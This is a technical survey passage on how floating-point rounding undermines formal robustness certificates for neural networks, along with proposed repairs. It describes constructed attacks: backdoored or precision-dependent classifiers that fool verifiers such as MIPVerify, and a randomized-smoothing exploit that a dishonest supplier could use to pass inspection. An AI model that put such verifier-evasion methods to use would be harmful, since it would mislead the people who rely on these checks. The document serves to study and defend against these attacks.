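Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced false certificates for normally trained networks. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and took 32 MIPVerify-certified images from each dataset. They dimmed each image until dimming it further by a factor of about 10^-7 would have lost the certificate. They then used the verifier to find the permitted image with the smallest margin, and added tiny random changes, hoping that rounding would push the margin below zero.

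They tried this on five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. In 82 of 320 cases they found an image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these, and a GPU method based on matrix multiplication accounted for 8. Either fault could have caused these failures, since MIPVerify's solver rounds in float64 and the networks round in float32, each implementation in its own way.

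The incomplete verifier CROWN, an ancestor of α,β-CROWN, did better because its bounds are looser. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the dimmed ones, so it gave no guarantee in the cases where rounding mattered. Jia and Rinard could get a false certificate from CROWN only by designing the network as well as the input. Verifiers often merge consecutive layers into one matrix when all the ReLUs between them are always active. Merging doesn't change the result in real arithmetic, but the merged calculation rounds differently from the layers that actually run.

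Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, say 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, guarantees the claim only if someone has also proved a limit on the verifier's error.

Zombori and colleagues constructed cases in which the error was in the verifier's calculation. They altered networks so that a value of 1 could disappear when added to a number above 2^53, where neighbouring float64 numbers are at least 2 apart. The deployed network added its terms in an order that kept the 1, so it agreed with the real-arithmetic model, but the solver inside MIPVerify lost the 1. The solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK all gave the wrong answer on each of 8,500 versions of a tiny test network.

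The researchers then added a backdoor to an MNIST classifier, so that a small change to one pixel shifted every predicted digit by one. The change was within the permitted radius for every test image, so all of them were vulnerable. MIPVerify reported that only 4.38% were, the same figure as for the original network. Less systematic tests of four other verifiers gave mixed results.

| Verifier | Method | Result |
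|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | MILP | Reported 4.38% of images as vulnerable instead of 100% |
| Neurify | Symbolic intervals and linear programming | Wrongly returned "safe" for all 1,000 images tested |
| nnenum | Sets of linear constraints | Wrongly returned "safe" for 180 of 980 images, "unknown" for the rest |
| RefinePoly | Linear bounds and MILP | Wrongly returned "safe" for 33 of 980 images, undecided on the rest |
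| ReluVal | Symbolic intervals | Correct on the tiny network; could not process the MNIST network |

RefinePoly's failure is notable because it combines MILP with DeepPoly, whose bounds are designed to allow for floating-point error. ReluVal gave correct answers, but Zombori and colleagues found signs in its code that a different attack might work. For example, it uses a fixed allowance for rounding, although the correct allowance depends on the numbers involved.

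Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence against their own attack: changing every weight by a random relative amount of up to 10^-9. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11% and permanently disabled the backdoor about half the time. In one case where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify now detected the problem on 98.3% of the test images. Two ordinary search-based attacks also found the original backdoor, on more than 30% and more than 90% of images, but both missed a modified version. The researchers acknowledge that none of this protects against other numerical attacks.

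### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it proves is true of the real-arithmetic model f(x; θ). It is practically sound if every property it proves is true of every output the deployed network r(x; θ, E) can produce. They prove that interval bound propagation and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

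These methods achieve theoretical soundness through outward rounding. Whenever the verifier computes an interval, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact value. This does not protect the deployed network, because rounding can make the network compute a different value. For example, a network that evaluates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in float32 gets 0, but the verifier's interval is only guaranteed to contain the exact result, 1.

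A verifier that works in float64 makes no rounding error here and returns the interval [1, 1], which is correct for the real-arithmetic model but excludes the value that the machine produces. A verifier that works in float32 but subtracts the large numbers first also returns [1, 1]. Outward rounding doesn't widen either interval, because both calculations are exact. If the network's decision depends on whether this sum is above 0.5, both verifiers certify the wrong decision.

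The verifier avoids this failure if it uses float32 and adds in the same order as the network. The exact value of 2^24 + 1 falls between two float32 numbers, so outward rounding gives [2^24, 2^24 + 2]. Subtracting 2^24 leaves [0, 2], which contains both the exact sum and the deployed result.

The same argument works for a whole network. Ordinary floating-point rounding preserves order, meaning that if one exact result is no larger than another, it is still no larger after both are rounded. So if the verifier applies the network's operations to the interval endpoints in the same order and number format, the deployed network's values stay within the intervals at every step. Interval bound propagation is therefore practically sound when execution is deterministic and the verifier follows it exactly.

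The verifier does not need outward rounding to be sound for the deployed network. With ordinary rounding in the example, it would return [0, 0], which is correct for the deployed network but wrong for the real-arithmetic model. Soundness for either one does not imply soundness for the other.

This positive result has a narrow scope. Plain intervals are often too loose to prove anything useful about a network that was not trained for interval verification. Tighter methods manipulate linear coefficients and merge layers, so their calculations do not follow the network's own steps. The argument also needs every machine operation to be monotonic. IEEE 754 guarantees this for a single addition, but it may not hold for GPU units that add several products at once. The verifier also needs the network's order of operations, which can change with the batch size on a busy server.

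### When the order can vary

If the order is not fixed, a practically sound verifier needs bounds that hold for every order and grouping. There are 15 ways to add four numbers in pairs, and more than 34 million ways to add ten. A dot product with thousands of terms has too many to try, so one might hope that a simple rule, such as sorting the terms by size, would give the smallest and largest results.

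Testing a sum only in its two sorted orders can miss a rounding error that another order produces. An example is adding 256, 2, 1 and 1 in bfloat16, where the numbers just above 256 are 2 apart and ties go to the neighbour whose last bit is 0. From largest to smallest, the running total is 256, 258, 260, 260. From smallest to largest, it is 1, 2, 4, 260. Both give the exact answer, 260. But in the order 256, 1, 1, 2, each 1 is rounded away and the total is 258. Only 2 of the 15 ways of adding the numbers give 258, so a few random trials could easily miss the error too.

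Szász and colleagues show that no simple ordering gives the extreme value in general. They conjecture that finding it is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient algorithm exists unless one also exists for a large family of difficult problems. Interval bound propagation is attractive because it takes little computation, but if the conjecture is right, computing the tightest practically sound interval is hard even for a single neuron with constant inputs.

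A verifier can avoid this search by using a looser bound that holds for every order of addition, such as the classical bound on the error of a dot product, but it then certifies fewer inputs. Other certificates are based on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change, or on randomized smoothing, which averages the network's answers over noisy inputs. These certificates also usually assume real arithmetic and need a similar correction.

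### A test in eight environments

To test whether existing verifiers had this weakness, Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depended on where it ran. They tested it in eight environments that differed in details such as number format and order of operations. When the behaviour depended on precision, the network's accuracy was either 98.11% or 0.11%. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so at the wrong precision the network systematically misclassified them.

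Ten configurations of well-known verifiers were then run on the altered networks. All ten missed both the behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest of the cases that depended on the order of operations.

These verifiers fail for the same reason as in the sum of constants. A calculation in the network gives one value in the verifier's arithmetic and another in the deployment environment, and later layers turn that difference into a different answer. The verifier's bounds can still be accurate for the calculation it performed. Running the network on test data would reveal the problem only in the affected environment.

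This experiment is strong evidence against treating a certificate as a guarantee when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. The supplier may know or control how the network will run, while a typical verifier receives only the network's structure and weights. The experiment does little to show how often an ordinary network would fail.

### How likely is a false certificate without an adversary?

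For an ordinary network in float32, accidental failures are probably rare. The attacks by Zombori and colleagues and by Szász and colleagues depend on calculations in which a rounding error drastically changes the result. Training does not normally produce such calculations, partly because it discourages very large weights.

The weight-noise experiment gives some idea of how stable ordinary certificates are. When Zombori and colleagues changed the weights of the original MNIST classifier by up to one part in a million, about 17 times the unit roundoff of float32, MIPVerify's result stayed the same for every test image. With changes of up to one part in a thousand, about twice the unit roundoff of float16, the share of vulnerable images fell from 4.38% to 4.37%. But the experiment tested one small classifier trained to be robust, and noise in the weights is only a rough substitute for rounding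 in the sums.

Jia and Rinard contradicted MIPVerify without altering the network, using carefully chosen images. In the most difficult case where their search succeeded, it started from a margin of 0.00032. For this to happen by chance, a naturally occurring image would have to be certified by a similarly tiny margin, and someone would then have to give the network one of the few nearby images that it misclassifies. An attacker might be able to find such images by searching for them.

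Murray found that robustness guarantees proved in real arithmetic can fail in floating-point execution, and that the discrepancies are larger in the lower-precision float16 format. Faults in the verifier's own arithmetic also happen by accident. Jia and Rinard reported that, by 2020, other researchers had seen MIPVerify and the SMT-based verifier Reluplex give occasional wrong answers on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify had returned "not a number" for some networks with pruned weights.

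### What has changed since

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. The organizers usually don't know the correct answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. The competition has tightened its rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, if the property was that an output stays below 1, one verifier could prove that the output never exceeds 0.99999, while another submitted an input with an output of 0.99999 as a violation.

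*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a new rule for checking counterexamples. The organizers checked the inputs with no tolerance and ran them on a CPU in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid, and any tool that claimed to have proved the property lost points. If the output violated it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still got full points, but other tools were not penalized.

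This makes practical soundness part of the score, at least for one environment. A verifier could lose 150 points for certifying a property that holds in real arithmetic if another tool found a violation in ONNX Runtime. The check catches a false certificate only if a competitor contradicts it, and it does not cover other hardware or number formats. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that using a fixed software setup makes borderline results reproducible but leaves them dependent on the implementation.

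Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. α,β-CROWN had 1 and solved 3,164 problems, while NeuralSAT had 94. Agate, a new tool, had 955, partly because of a late bug in its handling of counterexamples. These counts are weak evidence about rounding, because they also include ordinary bugs. Two benchmarks test directly for false proofs. SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles with known answers, and SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks.

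The verifiers themselves have changed less. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but its competition entry makes no claim about soundness under rounding. PyRAT, which came third in 2025 and 2026, claims floating-point soundness, though its 2026 description limits the claim to CPUs. ACT compares its bounds with outputs from sampled runs of the network, which can expose an unsound bound but cannot prove that the others are sound. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, still describe a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of verifiers and their floating-point implementations. Another line of work, which includes *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), verifies the program that executes the network instead of a real-arithmetic model of the network.

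The organizers plan more rigorous soundness tests and eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. A checker that uses exact arithmetic would catch errors caused by the verifier's rounding, but it would still accept a correct proof about the wrong function. The verification problem must therefore also specify which function the proof is about.

Until recently, the standard language for writing verification problems could not specify a number format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds types such as float32 and float64, along with a version in which all numbers are real. Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 was available in the new language. But a type fixes only which values a number can take. The order of operations has to come from a formal definition of the network's file format, and ONNX, the format the competition uses, does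 not have one. A working group formed in 2024 to write a definition for part of ONNX, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

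## Does a safety margin absorb the rounding?

Many certificates are conservative. A method that overestimates how far a network's output can change rejects some inputs that are in fact robust, and the inputs it accepts are usually robust by a wider margin than it certifies. Float32 rounding errors are tiny, so this extra margin might absorb them. Certificates based on Lipschitz constants are a good test, because they are conservative by design and widely used.

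### The Lipschitz check

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. Suppose a network gives x the label t, and let m(x) be the score of t minus the score of some other class. If L is a Lipschitz constant for m, then for any two inputs

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between them. So every x′ within distance ε of x has a margin of at least m(x) − Lε. The label cannot change to the other class if

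m(x) > Lε,

and the certifier repeats this check for every other class.

To find L, the certifier bounds each layer separately. A weight matrix W stretches a vector by at most its spectral norm, ‖W‖. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, and biases cancel when one output is subtracted from another. L is therefore the product of the spectral norms of all layers but the last, times the length of the difference between the last layer's weight rows for the two classes. L depends only on the weights, so the certifier computes it once per network.

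For example, suppose a network has two inputs. Its hidden layer doubles the first, leaves the second alone and applies ReLU, which gives h₁ and h₂. Class A scores 2h₁ and class B scores −h₁ + 4h₂. The hidden layer's spectral norm is 2, and the two output rows differ by (3, −4), which has length 5, so L = 2 × 5 = 10. For the input (1, 0.125), the scores are 4 and −1.5, so the margin is 5.5 and the check certifies any radius below 0.55. The nearest point where the two classes tie is about 0.76 away, so over a quarter of the true radius is left as slack. This slack arises because the two layers stretch their inputs most in different directions.

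### A verified certifier with false certificates

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built a certifier on this check and proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so no rounding in its own arithmetic goes unnoticed.

They had found several faults in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. It accepted any output whose scores were all equal, and rounding made it compute L = 0 for networks with very small weights. They triggered another bug by repeatedly halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's, which barely affects the true L. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of MNIST test images were correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

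Their proof rules out such faults, but it assumes the network computes in real arithmetic. Murray therefore searched for false certificates on the same three image classifiers. The search moves from a test image to the decision boundary, where rounding alone can determine the label, then backs away as long as the certifier still accepts the point. It found 30 false certificates for each model in each of float16, float32 and float64, and exact arithmetic confirmed them all.

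In float32, the radii of these certificates were only about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6. The standard radii for the three models are 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. A second search, at those standard radii, found no ordinary 8-bit images that contradicted the certificates of test images. The search can miss counterexamples, so its result is evidence of safety but not proof.

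The false certificates have tiny radii because the slack shrinks with the radius while the rounding error does not. In the example above, the check allows the margin to change at a rate of 10, but the true rate is at most about 7.2, which leaves at least 2.8ε of slack. The rounding error depends on the size of the numbers in the network, not on ε, so it exceeds the slack when ε is small enough. At ordinary radii the slack is normally far larger than the error, unless something in the network magnifies the error.

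Large terms that cancel can cause large rounding errors. Murray added a bias B to every neuron in the last hidden layer and chose the output biases to cancel it. B was one million for MNIST, three million for Fashion MNIST and four million for CIFAR-10. In real arithmetic, B has no effect on the scores. In float32, however, neighbouring numbers are 1/16 apart near one million and 1/4 apart near three or four million. Adding B rounds each activation to a multiple of that spacing, and subtracting B later does not restore the lost digits.

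L does not depend on the biases, so the certifier's bound on the rate of change stays the same. The second search now refuted certificates at the standard radii with real 8-bit images, for 24 test images on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. Slack therefore seems to be enough for an honestly trained float32 network at a meaningful radius, but not for a network from an untrusted supplier.

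### Two repairs that do not work

Finding a Lipschitz constant for the deployed network, instead of the real-arithmetic model, would do little to repair the guarantee, because rounding turns a smooth function into a step function. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, while 256 + 1.0078125 rounds to 258. The inputs 1 and 1.0078125 are neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, 1/128 apart, so the rounded function changes at a rate of 256 between them, while the exact function x + 256 changes at a rate of 1. Because a format has finitely many numbers, some enormous constant would cover every jump, but a check that used it would certify almost nothing.

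Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) show in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that no fixed safety margin, subtracted from every certified radius, is large enough for every model. For a linear classifier with weights w and bias b, the distance from an input x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. They constructed a linear model with inputs of 3.3 billion and weights of 3.3 billionths for which the computed distance was wrong by as much as 1,000.

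They also attacked ordinary models. On linear classifiers trained on MNIST, they found misclassified images inside the computed radius for up to 23.24% of test images. But they calculated the distance between the original and misclassified images in floating point, which also rounds. When they required a proved upper bound on the distance, the highest success rate fell to 0.16%, so most of the successes depended on rounding in the distance. On a normally trained neural network, a MILP verifier wrongly certified 15.83% of the 9,671 radii they tested, but they used only the rounded distance for that test.

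Their remedy is to compute the radius with outward-rounded intervals and report the lower end. On random linear classifiers, this cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to zero. The method controls rounding in calculating the certificate, but a deep network's own rounding needs a separate bound.

### A check that includes the rounding

Murray's repair keeps L for the real-arithmetic model and adds a deviation bound, a proved limit on how far the deployed margin can lie from the real-arithmetic one. Let E_centre be this limit at x itself, and E_ball a limit that holds for every input within ε of x. The proof has three steps:

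1. The deployed margin at x′ is at least the real-arithmetic margin at x′ minus E_ball.
2. The real-arithmetic margin at x′ is at least the one at x minus Lε.
3. The real-arithmetic margin at x is at least the deployed margin at x minus E_centre.

Together they give a new check, in which the certifier can observe the left-hand side by running the network:

deployed margin at x > Lε + E_centre + E_ball.

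The two limits come from the recurrence D_k = α_k × D_(k−1) + β_k, which carries the error from layer to layer. The factor α_k is the layer's spectral norm plus a small correction. The layer's new error, β_k, is roughly κ × ‖|W|‖ × r, where κ is about (n + 1)u for sums of n terms. |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed, because rounding errors need not cancel when the terms do. r is an upper limit on the length of the vector that enters the layer. It starts at ‖x‖ + ε so that the result covers the whole ball, not just its centre.

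In the two-input example at radius 0.5, Lε is 5 and the margin is 5.5. Murray's formulas give a total rounding allowance of about 0.000009 in float32, so the input still passes. In bfloat16 the allowance is about 0.60, so the input fails, and the largest radius the check can certify falls from 0.55 to about 0.49.

The allowance also guards against the huge biases, because they make it very large. In the altered MNIST network, 128 activations near one million form a vector of length about 11 million. With κ at about 7.7 × 10^-6, the allowance for the output layer alone is roughly 87 times the size of its weights. The new certifier accepted nothing on the three altered networks at the standard radii, and it rejected every false certificate from the first search.

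The error bound is valid only if nothing overflows. Before each layer, the certifier checks that the largest possible product and sum, including error from earlier layers, fit within the format's range. This check uses the previous layer's deviation bound, and the next deviation bound relies on the check. The bounds can therefore be proved one layer at a time, starting at the input, where the deviation is zero.

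The spectral norms must not be underestimated either. The usual method, power iteration, approaches the true value from below, so it can make L too small. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is a safe upper bound, but on Murray's models it was 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer, and these factors multiply across layers.

Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, as does Murray. Each round replaces W with WᵀW, which squares the spectral norm and makes the largest direction dominate. After several rounds, the certifier takes the Frobenius norm and undoes the squaring with square roots, which gives an upper limit on the spectral norm. The example's hidden layer has a spectral norm of 2, and its upper limit falls from 2.236 to 2.031 after one round and 2.001 after two. With exact fractions, this calculation took tens of hours on the first layer of the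 CIFAR-10 network. Murray runs the multiplications in float64 and adds a proved bound on their error. The whole network then takes 19.5 seconds, and the norms match the exact calculation to within a few parts in 10^11.

### The cost in certified inputs

Murray tested the new check on six networks, including two for handwritten characters (EMNIST) and one for particle physics data (HIGGS). The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified. "Measured" is an optional mode for testing before deployment. It also runs the network in float64 and tightens the worst-case limits using the observed activation sizes and the difference between the two runs.

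| Network | Radius | Real arithmetic | Float32, standard | Float32, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses 27 points in the standard mode. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses about one point, so network size is not the cause. CIFAR-10 images have many more input values, which increases rounding error, and a smaller certified radius, which reduces Lε. The rounding allowance was on average slightly larger than Lε on CIFAR-10, compared with 8% of Lε on EMNIST.

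On HIGGS, the loss also rose with width, from 0.4 points at 128 neurons per hidden layer to 5.9 points at 1,024, although the measured mode kept it to 1.4 points or less.

The number of certified inputs lost depends even more on the format. In float64 the check certified the same inputs as in real arithmetic, but in float16 it certified none, in any mode. The check is still sound in float16, but its worst-case bounds are too large to be useful, which rules it out for the formats in which most large models run.

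Murray compared the method with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that can also account for the network's rounding. ERAN's float32 setting certified almost nothing on four of five image networks. Murray therefore built a more lenient version, which runs the analysis in float64 and allows for only part of the float32 rounding. The next table gives the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies.

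| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 measured | ERAN, real arithmetic | ERAN, generous float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

ERAN adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the layers. Murray's check adds one allowance to the final margin. It is also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, while the generous version of ERAN takes 92 to 547 milliseconds on a GPU.

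Each method had an advantage in this comparison. ERAN limits each pixel separately, and Murray chose those limits so that ERAN had to cover only a subset of the inputs that the Lipschitz check covers, which made ERAN's task easier. Murray's method benefited from the networks, which had all been trained to have small Lipschitz constants.

### Which executions the certificate covers

Whether Murray's certificate is sound in practice depends partly on whether its error bound holds for every summation order. The mathematical bound does, because it rests on the classical dot-product bound. Each of the two error limits covers every order, so the network can add in one order when the margin at x is measured and in another when it later processes x′. The guarantee therefore still holds on a server that changes its summation order with the batch size.

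Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq using a library that adds the terms one after another, so the machine-checked proof covers only that order. The extension to other orders relies on a standard textbook result that is not part of the Rocq proof. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray audited it and found that its real-arithmetic part exactly reproduced the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' verified program on the three image models.

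The theory also assumes that every operation rounds in the standard way. TensorFlow breaks this assumption in float32 because it replaces subnormal numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks in NumPy. A pen-and-paper extension handles this case by enlarging the absolute-error terms in the bounds and allowing for a tiny error in the input. The theory still does not cover fused GPU operations, reduced-precision accelerators, or activation functions that round, such as sigmoid. The certificate is therefore practically sound for simple ReLU networks on hardware that follows the standard, whatever the summation order, but nobody has shown this for a tensor core.

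### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier F, whatever its structure, into a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the answer that F gives most often. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier.

The proof uses the overlap between clouds of noise. If x and x′ are close, most noisy copies of x could also have been noisy copies of x′, so F cannot treat the two clouds very differently. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, the resulting bounds depend only on how often F gives the answer at x and how far away x′ is. If F gives class A with probability p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then at distance r the probability of A is still at least

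Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64, and at distance 0.3 the probability of A is still at least 75%. In practice the certifier estimates p from perhaps 100,000 samples and accepts a small risk, often 0.1%, that the estimate is too high.

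Noise of size 0.5 is millions of times larger than a float32 rounding error, so smoothing looks like the method least likely to suffer from rounding. But the proof allows F to be any function at all, including one that examines the last bits of its input. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed such a function. For a = 210/255, about 0.82, it returns 1 if

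(x − a) + a = x,

and 0 otherwise. In real arithmetic it always returns 1. In floating point, it detects whether x could have come from adding noise to a.

If the noisy value is near 0.1, the float64 numbers around it are 2^-56 apart. If the original value was 0.82, the noise must be near −0.72, where float64 numbers are 2^-53 apart, so the sum can land on only one in eight of the float64 numbers near 0.1. If the original value was 0, the sum can land on any of them. The last bits of the noisy value can therefore reveal which value the noise was added to.

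With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the function returned 1 for every sample at a, and the standard method certified a radius of at least 1.26. The point 0 is within that radius, 0.82 from a, but the function returned 1 for only 46% of samples there. The smoothed answer at 0 is therefore 0, and the certificate is false.

Images make the problem worse because they contain thousands of values. Voráček and Hein estimate that for a typical CIFAR-10 image they can find a second image, differing by at most 2/255 in each value, such that a noisy copy of the first has at most a 2 × 10^-7 chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. In real arithmetic, the two sets of noisy copies would overlap almost completely. They used this floating-point effect to build a two-class classifier that is certified at radius 3 on all of the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each has a counterexample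 within distance 1. A dishonest company could hide such a classifier inside a normal one to pass an inspection on a known test set.

### Sound smoothing

Voráček and Hein fix this by rounding the noisy image to whole pixel levels before F receives it. All noisy images then share one grid, so the last bits carry no information about the original. Adding ordinary floating-point noise and then rounding would still leave errors from the noise generator. The method instead draws random integers and compares them with thresholds, precomputed to high precision, that give each pixel level the right probability. The only remaining assumption is a source of fair random bits.

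This barely lowers the share of images certified, and it adds little time when all images share the same noise samples. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the sound method certified 60.0% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 60.2% for the ordinary method. It took 9.87 seconds per image with shared noise samples and 31.70 seconds with fresh noise for each image, while the ordinary method took 9.82 seconds. For the artificial function above, the sound method certified a radius of only 0.6, which is less than the distance to the counterexample.

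Unlike the Lipschitz check, the repaired method needs no deviation bound, because F can be any function, including the deployed network itself with all its internal rounding. The argument works equally well for a float16 or quantized network. However, F must behave the same way during certification and in use, and its answers must not depend on earlier inputs. Changing the GPU or number format gives a new F, which requires a new certificate.

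Evidence of accidental failures in smoothing is weak. Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between the two methods on ordinary networks. Jin and colleagues reported successful attacks on up to 21.11% of MNIST images, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result. They point out that the attack judged the smoothed classifier by a simple majority of samples and tried many candidates, so some apparent successes could be due to chance.

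The random bits are a more practical weakness. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered one bit in every 64 inside a common random-number generator. Smoothing's robustness estimates were then off by a factor of up to 81, yet the generator still passed the standard randomness tests from the US standards agency NIST. Voráček and Hein recommend cryptographically secure generators.

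Not all researchers have adopted the sound method. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) uses ordinary numerical routines in its experiments and states, citing Voráček and Hein, that it does not claim soundness against floating-point attacks.

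## Can the exact machine arithmetic be verified instead?

A verifier can analyze the machine's own operations bit by bit, instead of bounding the gap between the deployed network and the real-arithmetic model. A proof based on this analysis applies directly to the deployed network and needs no allowance for rounding.

### One neuron as a logical formula

The method is simplest for quantized networks that compute only with integers. Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as an integer code and keeps the binary point in one place, so with F bits after the point, code c means c/2^F. Take F = 2, so that codes count quarters. A neuron with weights 0.75 and −0.5 and bias 0.25 has the codes 3, −2 and 1. For the inputs 1.25 and 0.5, with codes 5 and 2, the machine works as follows:

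1. It adds the products: 3 × 5 − 2 × 2 = 11.
2. It shifts the sum right by two places, which divides by 4 and drops the remainder. This gives 2.
3. It adds the bias code, which gives 3.
4. It clamps the result between zero and a fixed maximum, which leaves 3.

Code 3 means 0.75, whereas the exact answer is 0.9375.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, write these steps as equations between bit vectors, which are variables with a fixed number of bits. For this neuron the equations are

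s = 3x₁ − 2x₂, t = (s shifted right by 2) + 1, y = clamp(t).

An SMT solver receives these equations, the condition on the inputs, and the negation of the property. Suppose the property is that the output exceeds 0.8 whenever the first input lies between 1.25 and 1.5 and the second is 0.5. This is true in real arithmetic, where the output is at least 0.9375. But the solver finds the counterexample x₁ = 5, where y is 3. It can do this by replacing each addition and multiplication with logic gates that compute it, then searching for bits that satisfy the whole circuit. If no such bits exist, the property holds for every input.

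Floating-point operations also become circuits, but larger ones. To add 256 and 1 in bfloat16, the circuit compares the exponents, shifts the significand of 1 right by eight places, adds and rounds. The formula has to allow for every possible shift, because the exponents depend on the input. It also has to handle infinities and "not a number".

### When a real-arithmetic proof gives the wrong answer

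Giacobbe and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, 784 of them inputs, and quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. They checked whether changing each pixel by one or two grey levels could cause a misclassification, and compared the exact answers with those of Reluplex, which assumes real arithmetic. The table covers the 244 images for which every check finished.

| Bits | Real-arithmetic proof wrongly passes the quantized network | Real-arithmetic check wrongly fails it | Quantized network is robust |
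|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 69.7% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 91.4% |

Most of the wrong passes at 6 bits are probably images that the quantized network misclassifies without any attack, since its accuracy on these images was 73.4%, compared with 94.7% before quantization. The 0.4% figures at 9 and 10 bits each represent a single image.

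The share of robust images rises with the number of bits and then levels off, but an individual image can lose robustness as bits are added. Rounding 5/16 (0.3125) to one, two and three fractional bits can give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375. If the boundary between two classes is at 0.3, only the two-bit version falls on the wrong side. Giacobbe and colleagues found images on which their classifier was robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10. A proof for one bit-width therefore does not cover a higher one.

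Testing could not fully replace exact verification either. A standard attack adapted to quantized networks missed adversarial examples that existed for 0.8% to 1.6% of the images at 6 to 9 bits.

The same encoding can compare two runs of one network. For a network that predicts students' mathematics scores, the researchers bounded how much the predictions could differ between two students who were identical except for gender. The bound was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, although the average prediction error hardly changed.

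### How hard the problem is

These checks took a median of 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10 bits. Even these times required rearranging the long sums into balanced trees, because with the usual left-to-right order every check above 6 bits ran out of time. The rearrangement does not change the function under test, because integer addition is associative. A floating-point verifier cannot rearrange sums this way, because changing the order of floating-point additions can change the result.

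Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, made the search much faster. They first used intervals to find neurons that could never reach one of the clamping limits, and removed those cases from the formula. They also gave each variable only as many bits as its range required and reused repeated multiplications. On a 6-bit MNIST network with 52,650 parameters, the median time fell from 2,798 seconds with the better of two baselines to 5 seconds, counting only checks that finished. The new method solved all 99 problems with a radius of one grey level and 54 of 97 with a radius of four. Removing unused cases helped most. Without it, the share of problems solved fell from 81% to 23%.

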